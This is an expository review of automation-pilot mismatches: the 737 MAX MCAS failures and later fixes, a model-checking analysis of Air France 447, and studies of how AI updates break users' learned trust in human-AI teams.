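The question of repeated activation came up in June 2016, after the test pilot reported that MCAS worked against his trim. One engineer saw no safety problem except that the pilot could fight MCAS and over time end up "in a large mistrim". Participants in a review meeting decided that false sensor readings required no redesign. After the first crash, Boeing told the FAA that its engineers and test pilots had judged repeated activations no worse than a single one. The Indonesian investigators found in a simulator that the column became too heavy to move after two activations without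 a response from the pilot.

### What the crews faced

Three crews met this failure in airline service, two of them on the same Lion Air aircraft on consecutive days.

| | Lion Air, day before the accident | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between the two sensors | About 20° | About 20° | About 59° |
| First MCAS movement | 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 9 seconds |
| Switches that disconnect the electric trim | Off, on again, then off for good | Not used | Off, then apparently on again |
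| Outcome | Landed at Jakarta | Crashed | Crashed |

In each case the trouble began as the aircraft took off, when the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started and kept going. The captain's display showed a lower airspeed and altitude than the first officer's, and alerts flagged both differences. MCAS activated only later, once the crew had retracted the flaps.

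The pilots of flight 610 first had to work out which instruments to trust. The first officer asked the controller for the aircraft's altitude and speed, and the crew began the checklist for unreliable airspeed. The first MCAS activation moved the stabiliser trim from 6.1 to 3.8 units on the cockpit scale, and the crew's first response brought it back only to 4.7. They then lowered the flaps for almost two minutes, which stopped MCAS, but their manual contained nothing that explained why. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes. They countered it each time until the end, when their inputs became too short to do so.

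On flight 302, the captain only partly corrected MCAS's first nose-down trim movement. He fully reversed the second, but the aircraft was still out of trim. The crew then disconnected the electric trim, so the nose-down setting stayed and they had to keep pulling back on the control column. About half a minute before impact, the data recorder registered two brief nose-up inputs from the pilots' trim switches, which could work only if someone had reconnected the electric trim. Five seconds later MCAS activated again, and the aircraft dived.

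### Whether the old checklist should have been enough

Some pilots and officials have argued that the crews did not need to know about MCAS, because following the checklist for a runaway stabiliser would have stopped it. The checklist works whatever is moving the stabiliser. The crew hold the column firmly, disengage the autopilot, disconnect the electric trim with two switches and then turn the trim wheel by hand.

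The Lion Air crew of the day before are good evidence for this view. They knew nothing of MCAS, but they noticed the automatic trimming, disconnected it and flew on to Jakarta by hand. The Indonesian investigators also blamed more than the design. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, reports that they listed nine contributing factors, and according to AVweb's *Lion Air* (2019) these included poor coordination in the cockpit, gaps in training and inadequate maintenance. The earlier crew's report after landing was also incomplete. They mentioned several alerts but left out the stick shaker and that they had disconnected the trim, so the next crew did not learn what had worked.

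The Ethiopian crew had more information than the crew in the first crash. Nine days after that crash, the FAA had ordered an addition to the flight manual, warning that a false angle-of-attack reading could cause repeated nose-down trim. If this happened, pilots were to disconnect the electric trim and leave it off for the rest of the flight. In later comments on the Ethiopian investigation, the US safety board held that the crew could have recovered by following the procedures in place at the time.

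However, the failure did not look much like the one in the checklist. Boeing expected pilots to recognise a continuous nose-down movement as a runaway stabiliser. MCAS instead moved the stabiliser for some seconds, until it stopped by itself or the pilots stopped it with their trim switches, and started again a little later. The alerts also pointed to other checklists. Even the crew who succeeded went through three checklists, needed several activations to see the pattern, and switched the electric trim back on once before leaving it off. On the Ethiopian flight, disconnecting the electric trim did not remove the nose-down setting that had already built up, and at high speed the air loads make the trim wheel hard to turn by hand.

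Boeing had assumed that crews would respond immediately and correctly. The NTSB found that the three crews reacted differently from one another and that none reacted as Boeing had assumed. Three flights are a small sample, but they are enough to refute that assumption. The checklist could save an aircraft if the crew chose it early and completed it, but the safety assessment was valid only if crews did so nearly every time.

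It is less certain that better information would have prevented the accidents. It would probably have helped the crew of flight 610, who spent their last minutes countering a function they did not know about. The Ethiopian crash suggests that a written warning was not enough, although the warning in the FAA's order did not mention MCAS. Boeing first described MCAS in a message to airlines three days after the order. In January 2019, Boeing still maintained in a letter to the FAA that MCAS did not affect the knowledge or skills pilots needed.

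### The single sensor

The design had a serious flaw that no manual could have fixed. The MAX has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one on any flight and did not compare it with the other. These sensors are exposed, and birds and airport equipment damage them fairly often. In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked whether a single sensor failure could affect MCAS, but Boeing still certified it with one sensor. The FAA (2020) lists the single sensor and the repeated commands as separate safety issues in its review.

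Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for its KC-46 military tanker. It used two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation and had less power, and the pilot could override it by pulling back on the column. If MCAS on the 737 MAX had also compared two sensors, the aircraft would probably have survived both failures even if no pilot had ever heard of the system. Because it did not, a fully informed crew would still have had to diagnose the problem and react in time.

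The safety assessment connected these two separate failures. Because Boeing expected pilots to correct an unintended activation promptly, it gave that hazard a rating that did not require a second sensor. The design therefore relied on pilots to back up a function that their training left out. An AI crew member would raise the same problem if its designers counted on the pilot to catch its errors and nobody checked that the pilot's training covered them.

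### What has changed since

Regulators grounded the MAX in March 2019, and the FAA allowed it to fly again in November 2020. The revised MCAS compares both sensors and stays off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it can no longer move the stabiliser too far for pilots to hold the nose up with the column alone. The alert for disagreeing sensors now works on every MAX.

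The manuals now describe MCAS, and Boeing no longer aims to avoid simulator training. Before flying the MAX, pilots must complete a course that includes a simulator session in which they see MCAS activate, deal with a runaway stabiliser and trim by hand. They also practise with a false angle-of-attack reading, the situation that Boeing's original tests left out.

In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers of airliners to tell the FAA about any system that can change the flight path or airspeed without a command from the crew, including how it can fail, and to report later changes to it. The manuals must describe the system and what to do when it behaves abnormally. The law addresses both problems from March 2016, when the FAA official had an outdated description of MCAS and the pilots ended up with none. In 2019 the NTSB had also asked manufacturers to test their assumptions about how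 pilots respond with all the alerts a failure would produce, a request that belongs to a wider reform of safety assessment.

A December 2022 law requires airlines to add to every MAX another, computed source of angle-of-attack data and a way for pilots to silence a false stall warning. The deadline is three years after the FAA certifies the 737-10, the longest version. During the changeover, an airline may operate some aircraft with these additions and some without, so its pilots will need to know before each flight which kind they have.

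## Air France 447: finding a mismatch by computer search

In the accidents described so far, investigators reconstructed the mismatch afterwards from recordings, documents and testimony. If engineers write down how an aircraft behaves and what its pilot may believe about it, a computer can search for dangerous combinations in advance. An appendix to the 2018 NASA study applies this method to the loss of Air France flight 447, which involved conventional automation and no AI.

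On 1 June 2009 the Airbus A330, bound from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, was cruising over the Atlantic at 35,000 feet. The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were at the controls. Ice crystals probably blocked the pitot tubes, which measure airspeed. The speed readings disagreed, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls changed from "normal law" to "alternate law", in which the computers no longer prevent a stall. The pilot flying pulled the nose up. His colleague told him to descend, but the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and stalled. A stall warning sounded for 54 seconds, and neither co-pilot mentioned it. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected. The crash killed 216 passengers and 12 crew, according to *Accident to the Airbus A330 registered F-GZCP operated by Air France*, published by the BEA, France's accident investigation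 bureau. The BEA described a chain of events that began with the inconsistent airspeeds and included "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path", according to AINonline's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012).

### The aircraft and the pilot as a state machine

A state machine describes a system as a set of variables, each with a few possible values, and rules for changing them. A turnstile, for example, is either locked or unlocked. A coin unlocks it, and a push locks it again. A model checker is a program that applies the rules in every possible order and looks for a state that the engineers have declared unacceptable. If it finds one, it prints the steps that lead there, called a counterexample. Because a model checker can cover every path the rules allow, it can find rare sequences that a simulation might miss by following one path at a time.

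Alves and colleagues gave their model nine main variables:

| Belongs to | Variable | Possible values | At the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Pitot tubes | Clear, blocked | Clear |
| Aircraft | Autopilot | Engaged, disengaged | Engaged |
| Aircraft | Stall protection | Enabled, disabled | Enabled |
| Aircraft | Instruments in conflict | Yes, no | No |
| Aircraft | Attitude | Level, dive, stall | Level |
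| Pilot | Stick | Forward, neutral, back | Neutral |
| Pilot's beliefs | State of the autopilot | Engaged, disengaged | Engaged |
| Pilot's beliefs | "Protection is on" | Held, not held | Held |
| Pilot's beliefs | "Protection is off" | Held, not held | Not held |

These variables allow 1,152 combinations (2⁷ × 3²), few enough for a computer to search almost instantly.

The aircraft follows three rules. When the tubes block, the autopilot disengages and stall protection turns off in the same step. Once the tubes are blocked, the instruments may conflict. If the stick is pulled back while protection is off, the aircraft may stall.

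The pilot also has three rules:

- If the autopilot is off, the pilot may notice. The pilot then believes it is off, but may either keep or drop the belief that stall protection is on.
- If the autopilot is on, the pilot may notice that, and then believes that protection is on too.
- If the pilot believes that the autopilot is off and protection is on, and the instruments conflict, the pilot may pull the stick back. The team labelled this rule "whoops".

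At each step, the aircraft and the pilot each act or do nothing. The model stores "protection is on" and "protection is off" as separate beliefs, so a pilot could hold both or neither. A component called the observer flags any history in which this happens, and the search excludes it. In the remaining histories, the pilot always holds exactly one of the two beliefs, though it may be false.

### Four steps to a stall

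The team asserted that the aircraft never stalls while the pilot's beliefs are consistent, and asked the model checker to find an exception. It found this one:

| Step | Aircraft | Pilot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The tubes block, the autopilot disengages and protection goes off. | Does nothing, and still believes that both are on. |
| 2 | The instruments conflict. | Notices that the autopilot is off, but still believes that protection is on. |
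| 3 | Nothing changes. | Pulls the stick back. |
| 4 | The aircraft stalls. | Realises that protection is off. |

No path to a stall is shorter under these rules, because the tubes must block before the pilot can notice anything, the pilot must notice before pulling back, and the stick must be back before the aircraft stalls.

This sequence is possible because the rule for noticing the autopilot lets the pilot correct one belief without correcting the other. If a pilot who noticed that the autopilot was off also had to conclude, in the same step, that protection was off, the aircraft could never stall in this model. The pilot pulls back only while believing that the autopilot is off and protection is on. Under the stricter rule, the pilot would stop believing that protection is on as soon as they noticed that the autopilot was off, and nothing would restore that belief because the autopilot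 never re-engages in the model.

The stall becomes possible again if the pilot learns about the lost protection even one step after learning that the autopilot is off, because the "whoops" rule can apply in between. In this model, the only pilot in danger is one who knows that the autopilot is off but not that the protection is lost. A pilot who notices neither change is safe, because pulling back requires the belief that the autopilot is off.

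On the real flight, the pilot monitoring read out the change to alternate law 11 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. The investigators thought the pilot flying might still not have fully understood the change or its implications. If so, the information reached the cockpit but did not correct his belief, much as in the second step of the counterexample.

### A trivialized accident

Alves and colleagues wanted to find out whether this way of modelling beliefs is feasible. They call their example "trivialized" and say they did not aim for accuracy.

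Some of the omissions affect what an engineer could conclude from the model. It has one pilot and no stall warning. Its steps have no duration, whereas on the real flight 46 seconds passed between the autopilot's disconnection and the continuous stall warning. No rule moves the stick forward or back to neutral, so the pilot's realisation in the last step is bound to come too late. A model for designing a better warning would need a rule for recovery, because a warning is meant to make the pilot undo the mistake.

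The pilot in the model also has only one reason for pulling back, whereas the investigators considered several. The pilot may have feared flying too fast, and the flight director, which disappeared and reappeared during the emergency, at times indicated a nose-up input. A pilot could act on either while knowing that stall protection was off. So although the stricter rule prevents every stall in the model, it might not have prevented this accident.

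The team wrote into the rules the possibility that a pilot might hold an outdated belief about stall protection. The search only worked out where that belief could lead. The model is small enough that a careful reader could find the same path by hand. The method becomes useful with dozens of modes and beliefs, when nobody can follow all the combinations.

### The same model with a software update

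The stale belief could also come from an unannounced software update. In this invented variation, stall protection used to stay on when the pitot tubes blocked, but a new release makes it switch off.

The model needs two more variables, one for which release the aircraft carries and one for whether anyone has briefed the pilot on the new release. A briefed pilot who notices that the autopilot is off concludes that protection is off too, while an unbriefed pilot still believes protection is on, as it would have been before the update.

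If mechanics can load the release before the briefing, the aircraft can stall in five steps: the update and then the four above. If the rules allow them to load it only after the briefing, no sequence leads to a stall. This second result holds only if briefed pilots never revert to what they learned before. Engineers could use such a search to decide which updates must wait until pilots have been briefed.

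### A logic of knowledge and belief

The appendix began as a study of a different method, Seth Ahrenbach and Alwyn Goodloe's agent safety logic. *Formal analysis of pilot error using agent safety logic*, a University of Missouri thesis on this method, treats pilot error as a failure of the human component of an information system.

The logic distinguishes knowing a statement P, written K(P), from believing it, written B(P). A known statement must be true. A believed one may be false, but nobody can believe both P and its opposite. The logic adds two principles: pilots act only if they believe the action is safe, and people who believe something also believe that they know it. Suppose that P is the condition that makes an action safe, and that a pilot takes the action although P is false. The argument then runs as follows:

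1. P is false, so the pilot does not know P.
2. The pilot acts, and therefore believes P.
3. The pilot therefore believes that he or she knows P.
4. If the pilot knew that he or she did not know P, the pilot would believe that as well, which would contradict the third line. So the pilot does not know that he or she does not know P.

Logicians call being aware of what one does not know "negative introspection". Ahrenbach and Goodloe blamed a lack of it for four accidents, including Air France 447.

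Ahrenbach (2018) analysed this accident with a later version of the logic in *Reasoning About Safety-Critical Information Flow Between Pilot and Computer*, and checked the reasoning with a proof assistant, a program that verifies each step. In this version, a hard nose-up command is safe only when the aircraft is in normal law and all three airspeed displays agree on cruising speed. During the accident, the aircraft was in alternate law and two of the displays showed a very low speed. Ahrenbach claims that the only explanation for the pilot's inputs is that he mistakenly believed he was in normal law. The evidence does not support such a strong claim, given the other explanations that the investigators considered.

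### Objections to the logic

Alves and colleagues rebuilt Ahrenbach and Goodloe's logic in PVS, a program for checking proofs. They confirmed that the conclusions follow from the axioms but still found the result unconvincing.

Their main technical complaint is that no axiom connects an action with the condition that makes it safe. The proof would work equally well if P were "today is Christmas Day" and it was actually some other day, and the conclusion would then be that the crash was due to the pilot's ignorance of the date.

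If P can be any statement, a pilot who acts must believe every statement, including "the wings are level" and "the wings are not level". The logic forbids believing both, so the axioms in the PVS version contradict one another, and any statement can be proved from them. The translation may be partly at fault, because Alves and colleagues left out definitions that they thought played no part in the axioms.

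Standard logics of knowledge include negative introspection as an axiom, meaning that an agent who doesn't know something knows that they don't know it. Ahrenbach and Goodloe omit this axiom and then blame accidents on its absence, which Alves and colleagues think looks contrived. They also consider a false belief a simpler explanation, and they proved within the same framework that the pilot held one.

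Adding the missing axiom causes a different problem. Combined with the principle that anyone who believes something also believes they know it, the axiom implies that every belief is knowledge. Since only true statements can be known, no pilot could then have a false belief. Alves and colleagues say their explanation by false belief would still hold with the axiom added, but it would hold only if the principle were dropped.

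Two of the four accidents raise another objection. Birgenair flight 301 and Aeroperú flight 603 took off with faulty air-data instruments. According to Alves and colleagues, the pilots knew their instruments were faulty but could not fly safely without them. Being more aware of what they didn't know would not have helped them.

Ahrenbach's version removes the Christmas problem by giving each action its own safety condition, but it keeps the disputed principle about belief. The paper first appeared in 2017, before the criticism, and Ahrenbach and Goodloe do not seem to have published a reply.

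Ahrenbach proposes a monitor that infers from an unsafe input which instrument readings the pilot has missed, then dims less important information until the input is corrected. Alves and colleagues would rather have the automation diagnose the faulty instruments and challenge the pilot's action directly. Both remedies depend on the machine having the current version of the safety condition.

Another of Ahrenbach's examples involves outdated training. In June 1992 the captain of Copa Airlines flight 201, flying from Panama City to Cali, had a faulty attitude indicator that showed a left bank. He rolled the aircraft 80 degrees to the right, and it dived into the jungle, killing everyone on board. Investigators believed that he had meant to switch his display to a working backup. Because of an outdated training module, he used a switch setting that instead sent his own faulty readings to the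 co-pilot's display. Ahrenbach's formulas include the captain's false belief about the bank in the last moments but not his false belief about the switch, so they leave out the training error that spoiled his attempt to check his readings.

### Comparing mental models with machines

Alves and colleagues trace their method to work that Rushby published in 2002. The method uses a model checker to search for situations in which a model of the automation and the pilot's mental model of it disagree. According to the appendix, the pilot's mental model may receive mistaken beliefs about the aircraft instead of its true state.

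The original form suits version mismatch well. Engineers could use the old edition of a procedure as the pilot's mental model and the new edition as the machine, then run both through the same flight. For the invented change in gear altitude, the search would stop at 2,500 feet, where the wheels come down under the old edition but not under the new one. An airline could use a list of such points to work out what its bulletin has to cover. The search would also catch changes that look harmless when each command is checked separately, which the landing gear analysis in the 2018 study could miss.

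*Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* combined the two methods to study Tarom flight 381, an incident in which an earlier Airbus speed protection surprised the pilots. The case study also showed why model checking alone struggles with this kind of automation. One likely reason is that speed and altitude vary continuously, while a state machine needs a limited set of values. If engineers divide speed into "slow", "normal" and "fast", they may lose the detail that triggers the automation.

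Later work has applied the method to a working prototype of an AI crew member. *A Framework for Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* describes a co-pilot agent for two situations, an unreliable sensor and an aborted landing. The framework also covers faults on the human side, such as a pilot who responds late. A translator automatically converts the agent's program into a form that a model checker can examine, so engineers could in principle repeat the check after every software release. The model of the pilot would still need updating by hand to reflect what pilots had learned about that release.

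The pilot remains the hardest part of the system to model. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) points out that engineers can model a machine because they design it, but a model of a person has to include psychology and behaviour that are difficult to formalise. Workload, trust, vigilance and situational awareness affect how a pilot performs, but nobody can measure them directly. A proof about a human-machine crew covers every situation in the model, so its value depends on whether real pilots behave as the model allows. Regulators certified the Boeing 737 MAX on a mistaken assumption about how pilots would react, and a formal proof based on that assumption would have been just as wrong.

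## Experiments on AI partners that change and on ways of introducing them

Experiments are needed to test whether a crew model is right about people. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) introduced the idea, which later studies built on, that a more accurate AI can make its team perform worse. People who work with an AI learn when they can rely on it. If an updated AI makes fewer errors overall but makes some where it used to be right, people keep relying on it in those cases.

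The team's shorter paper, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), gives the example of a doctor whose AI predicts, with 95% accuracy, which patients will soon be readmitted to hospital. Over a year the doctor learns that its predictions for elderly patients are safe to follow. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and may make wrong decisions about some of them.

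For example, suppose the old AI is right on 80 out of 100 cases. The user has learned which 80, trusts the AI on those and handles the other 20 correctly without it. The new AI is right on 90 cases, but on only 72 of the 80 where the user trusts it.

| | The 80 trusted cases | The other 20 cases | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old AI alone | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Team with the old AI | 80 | 20 | 100 |
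| New AI alone | 72 | 18 | 90 |
| Team with the new AI, habits unchanged | 72 | 20 | 92 |

The team now gets eight fewer cases right, although the AI alone gets ten more right. The 18 cases that the new AI gets right outside the trusted group don't improve the team's result, because the user was already handling them. If the user learned the new pattern, the team could return to 100 correct cases, and the user would handle only ten cases instead of 20.

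A pilot who has read every bulletin could still be in the same position after an update to an AI crew member. The outdated part of the pilot's mental model would be the sense of when the AI is reliable. Pilots develop that sense from experience, and a manual may not describe it at all.

### Measuring compatibility and training for it

Update compatibility is the share of cases the old version of an AI got right that the new version also gets right:

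C = (cases both versions get right) ÷ (cases the old version gets right)

In the example, C is 72 ÷ 80, or 0.9. A score of 1 means that the update introduced no new errors. New errors affect a user only when that user trusts the AI. But a developer with thousands of users can't track when each of them trusts it, so Bansal and colleagues count all new errors.

They then measured how compatible ordinary updates are. For each of three tasks, they trained one model on 200 examples and its successor on 5,000. The tasks were predicting whether a convict would reoffend, whether a borrower would default and whether a patient would die in hospital. The successors were all more accurate, but their compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. At the lowest score, the new model got wrong 60% of the cases that the old one had got right. Few real updates involve 25 times as much data, so these figures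 may overstate the problem, but they do show that a more accurate model can still have low compatibility with the one it replaces.

The reason lies in how developers train models. Training minimises a loss, a number that grows with the model's errors, and the usual loss takes no account of what the previous version got right. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty:

new loss = L + λ × D

L is the usual loss. D is the same loss counted only on cases that the old version got right, so it penalises new errors, and the weight λ sets the size of that penalty. Raising λ at first improved compatibility and barely reduced accuracy, but raising it further reduced accuracy sharply. The team also tried training the new model to imitate the old one's outputs, but this pushed it to copy the old mistakes too.

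For a cockpit, the score has two weaknesses. It counts every case equally, so a score of 0.999 could hide a new error in the one emergency where the pilot most needs help. It also assumes that the right answer stays the same. In the invented example where the gear altitude changes from 2,500 to 1,800 feet, the old machine was wrong by the new procedure to lower the wheels at 2,500 feet, so the score excludes that case. The update could score a perfect 1 and still surprise a pilot who missed the bulletin. An airline would therefore also want to count every situation in which the two versions act differently, whichever is right.

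### What an update did to players

Bansal and colleagues studied how people cope with an update by hiring online workers to play a game in which an AI called Marvin judged whether objects were defective. For each object, a worker could accept Marvin's answer or choose "compute", which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting a correct answer earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16.

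Marvin was right 80% of the time at first. Always accepting its advice would have earned workers nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0), so they could make money only by learning when Marvin failed. The failures followed a pattern in the visible features. For instance, Marvin might be wrong about blue squares.

The game lasted 150 rounds. After 75, the researchers updated Marvin to 85% accuracy. For one group, the pattern of failures stayed the same. A second group got a compatible update, which narrowed the pattern, for example from all blue squares to small blue squares, and added no new errors. A third group got an incompatible update, which made Marvin wrong about objects it used to judge correctly. The compatible update improved the team's results, while the incompatible one left the workers worse off than if Marvin had never been updated. Results in the incompatible group fell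 after the update, then stabilised as the workers learned the new pattern.

The payoffs contributed to this result. A worker who knew the pattern perfectly could earn an average of 3.2 cents per object before the update and 3.4 cents after it, so the better AI was worth at most 15 cents over the remaining 75 rounds, less than the cost of accepting one wrong answer. With milder penalties, an incompatible update might have done no harm. In flying, though, the penalty for misplaced trust can be far more than four times the reward for a correct decision.

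Pilots would also relearn more slowly than the workers, who saw the result of every decision immediately. Suppose an update introduces an error in a situation that arises on one flight in 500. A pilot who makes 250 flights a year would meet that situation about once every two years, and by then the machine might have changed again.

### Updates fitted to one user

Users rely on an AI for different kinds of cases, so a developer could update it in a way that preserves its accuracy on the cases that matter to each user. Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, give more weight in training to the kinds of cases a particular user has met before. They describe a doctor who specialises in moles on the face. An update that raises overall accuracy from 70% to 90% but lowers accuracy on facial moles to 60% would be bad for that doctor.

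They measured the trade-off between accuracy and compatibility across the full range of penalty weights. Personalising improved it by around 20% on average and by more than 300% for one user. In the experiment with the largest gain, three of the ten users did slightly worse than with the ordinary penalty, and gains tended to be larger for people whose history differed most from everyone else's.

The "users" in the experiment's dataset were students, and the model predicted whether they would answer a question correctly. Nobody worked with the model or took its advice, so the results don't show that a personalised update preserves trust or prevents mistakes. The method would also be awkward for an airline, whose pilots change aircraft from one flight to the next. Each pilot's version would have to follow the pilot between aircraft, or the pilot would have to fly with a version personalised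 for someone else. Personalisation would also give engineers many more versions to test.

### When language models change

Developers now update language models several times a year, and researchers have adapted the idea of compatibility to them. *MUSCLE* (2024) extends the count of new errors to tasks such as summarising, where answers can be better or worse rather than simply right or wrong. It also argues that a model that cannot improve on an answer should at least stay consistent with what the user expects.

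Updates often disturb behaviour that nobody has written down. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) compared successive versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3, and found that performance fell in 22.9% of cases. Large drops were almost twice as common for requirements not stated in the prompt (the written instructions to the model). One GPT-4o update, for instance, made the model 48% less likely to produce text that was easy to skim.

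A pilot might depend on the same kind of unstated behaviour. Suppose an AI crew member has always announced a turn a few seconds before making it, although it isn't required to. Pilots would learn to wait for the announcement. An update could remove the announcement and still pass every test derived from the requirements.

The effect of one update also does not predict the effect of the next. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested models that grade essays, including three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement between graders, agreement rose by 0.03 to 0.06 from version 4 to 4.5, then fell by 0.09 to 0.13 from 4.5 to 4.6. A user who concluded from the first update that new versions grade better would have been wrong about the second.

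Users of these services may not know that anything has changed. *Silent Updates* (2026) examines whether outsiders can determine from providers' public documents when a model has changed, and points out that the model in the compliance documents may not be the one in service. *Update Opacity* (2026) describes how the user's mental model "remains anchored to an earlier system state". An airline should find it easier to know when the model has changed, because it could load a frozen model and record its version number. But a pilot could learn from the number only that the machine is different, not what it now does differently.

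One proposal is to give users an "update card" that lists changes in performance, limitations and likely errors. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) describes this idea and explains why it may not be enough: a card covers general characteristics, not why the new version reasons differently about a given case. Cards also become impractical if a system changes every other day. An AI crew member would presumably change much less often, so cards seem more workable in aviation than in the settings their critics are concerned about.

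*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti and Oyinloye, 2026) takes another approach, proposing "compatibility gates" that block a new version until it passes tests grouped by type of risk. In an exploratory trial, such targeted tests found deterioration that overall scores missed. A gate could keep an incompatible release out of the aircraft, but because it tests only the AI, it would let through a good release that the pilots knew nothing about.

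Users also ask for time to adjust. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) analyses Reddit discussions about new chatbot models and finds that people experience a release as a change to a familiar system. It recommends keeping established models available during the transition where possible. In a cockpit, that would mean certifying and maintaining two versions at once. Reddit users who post about a release are unlikely to be typical of all users, let alone pilots.

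### How quickly people revise their view of an AI

Incompatible updates would do little damage if people quickly noticed that an AI had changed. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people worked with an AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each of 30 trials, participants learned whether the AI had been right, then estimated how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3% of trials, they did not change their estimate.

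On average, participants changed their estimates by about half as much as a statistical benchmark called for. Among the estimates that changed, the average was about 95% of the benchmark change. The overall average therefore combines many unchanged estimates with a smaller number of substantial changes. Participants were more likely to change an estimate when the result was more surprising. Biswas and colleagues warn against treating the unchanged estimates as a failure to learn, because people may have rounded their estimates or made changes too small to report.

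Standing still can also be reasonable, as the benchmark's formula shows:

new belief = (S × p + successes) ÷ (S + successes + failures)

Here p is the starting belief and S is the number of past cases that belief is worth. If someone thinks an AI is right 90% of the time and that belief is worth ten cases, one failure lowers it to 82% (9 ÷ 11). If the belief is worth 500 cases, one failure lowers it only to 89.8% (450 ÷ 501). An experienced pilot's belief is of the second kind, and the pilot would be right to give a single error little weight, provided the AI has not changed since the pilot gained that experience. After an update, some of those 500 cases no longer count, but a pilot who has not heard about the update has no reason to discount them. This is a good argument for announcing even updates that seem minor.

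The AI in this experiment did not change. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), which covers the same three tasks, notes that the AI's answers were scripted and leaves AI with changing accuracy to future work.

People do adapt when they can experiment freely. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) asked 1,893 people to recreate a picture by writing prompts for an image generator. Each person used either the older DALL-E 2 or the newer DALL-E 3, without knowing which, and had at least ten tries. Those with the newer model came closer to the target. When the researchers ran prompts written for the older model through the newer one, they got 51% of the improvement. The other 49% came from people writing different prompts for the newer model.

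Unlike Marvin's players, people with old habits would still have gained from this upgrade, but only half as much. Users can also see at once that a picture is poor and simply try again. The experiment compared different people on different models, so nobody had old habits to unlearn. An automatic step that rewrote each prompt to improve it wiped out 58% of the newer model's advantage. A machine that silently "corrects" a pilot's instructions could interfere with the pilot's learning in the same way, though writing image prompts is very different from flying.

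### Showing people what changed

Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, studied updates that respond to the user's own feedback. They had 280 people train an agent that collected coloured balls on a grid while avoiding lava. Participants watched it play and corrected its moves. The system then switched to whichever of several ready-made versions best matched the corrections, and this happened five times.

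In a group that received every feedback-based update automatically, only 65% of the updates improved the agent's play across a range of boards. The other participants could accept or reject each update after watching the old and new versions side by side. Some watched them play on the board where they had given feedback, some on a random board, and some on the board where the two versions' scores differed most.

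When an update made the agent worse overall, people who saw the board with the greatest difference chose correctly 72.7% of the time, while those who saw the familiar board did so 42.0% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. The familiar board was better only for judging performance on that same board. Participants were about equally satisfied with all the demonstrations, so pilots' satisfaction with a course on a new release would be a poor test of the course.

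For an AI crew member, this is a reason to build the course around the situations in which the old and new versions differ most. Engineers could find these situations with a model checker or in simulation. A replay of a normal flight might look familiar and teach pilots very little. Boeing 737 MAX pilots now receive similar training, in which they see MCAS activate in a simulator, although MCAS is conventional automation. Solomon and colleagues had an easier job than an airline would, because every board had a score, whereas it is harder to say which of two ways of flying an approach is better.

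### A document or a practice round

Pilots need an introduction to a new AI partner as well as to its updates. In *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of introducing one. Their 60 participants were students and staff from a university who played or had played video games. Each flew a simulated surveillance aircraft alongside a second aircraft controlled by an agent. The pair had four minutes to identify targets and, at closer range, the weapons of hostile ones. Hostile targets could damage the pair's aircraft. The agent followed fixed rules and did not learn.

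Before four scored rounds, 20 people read a six-page document about how the agent made decisions and what it was good and bad at. Another 20 flew a practice round with the agent. The remaining 20 learned only which commands it accepted.

| | Document | Practice round | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score per round | 1,287 | 1,295 | 1,275 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 140 | 253 | 236 |
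| Quiz on the agent's behaviour, out of 3 | 1.85 | 1.84 | 1.50 |
| Correct on a question about one numerical threshold | 45% | 47% | 30% |

Neither the scores nor the quiz results differed significantly between the groups, but with only 20 people in each, the study could have missed a modest effect. The groups did behave differently, mostly in the first two rounds. The agent's aircraft withstood damage better than the human's, so it made sense to send it after the weapons. The two groups that had been introduced to the agent did this more often than the third group, which worked it out later on its own.

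Participants who read the document gave better explanations of how the agent worked than those who did the practice round, but eight of the readers said they needed a round or two before they could use what they had read. Readers also kept the agent under closer control and tended to leave all the dangerous work to it. This produced steady scores but ruled out the highest ones, which required the human to take risks too. Participants who had practised were more willing to let the agent run by itself because they had seen what it did, but they also reported more effort and frustration.

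The threshold question most resembles a change in a procedure. The agent gave priority to one quarter of the map only if it held at least seven more unknown targets than the next, and the quiz asked what the agent would do if the difference was six. Fewer than half of the readers answered correctly, although their document explained the agent's decision rules. Most participants found the document's formulas too complex to use during play. If a bulletin about an AI crew member consists mainly of changed thresholds, its readers may remember that something changed but not the new number.

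Bowers and colleagues recommend combining a document, structured practice and free experimentation. This is sensible, but they did not test the combination. They also kept the agent the same throughout, so their results apply to people meeting a new partner. People who already know an earlier version might react differently.

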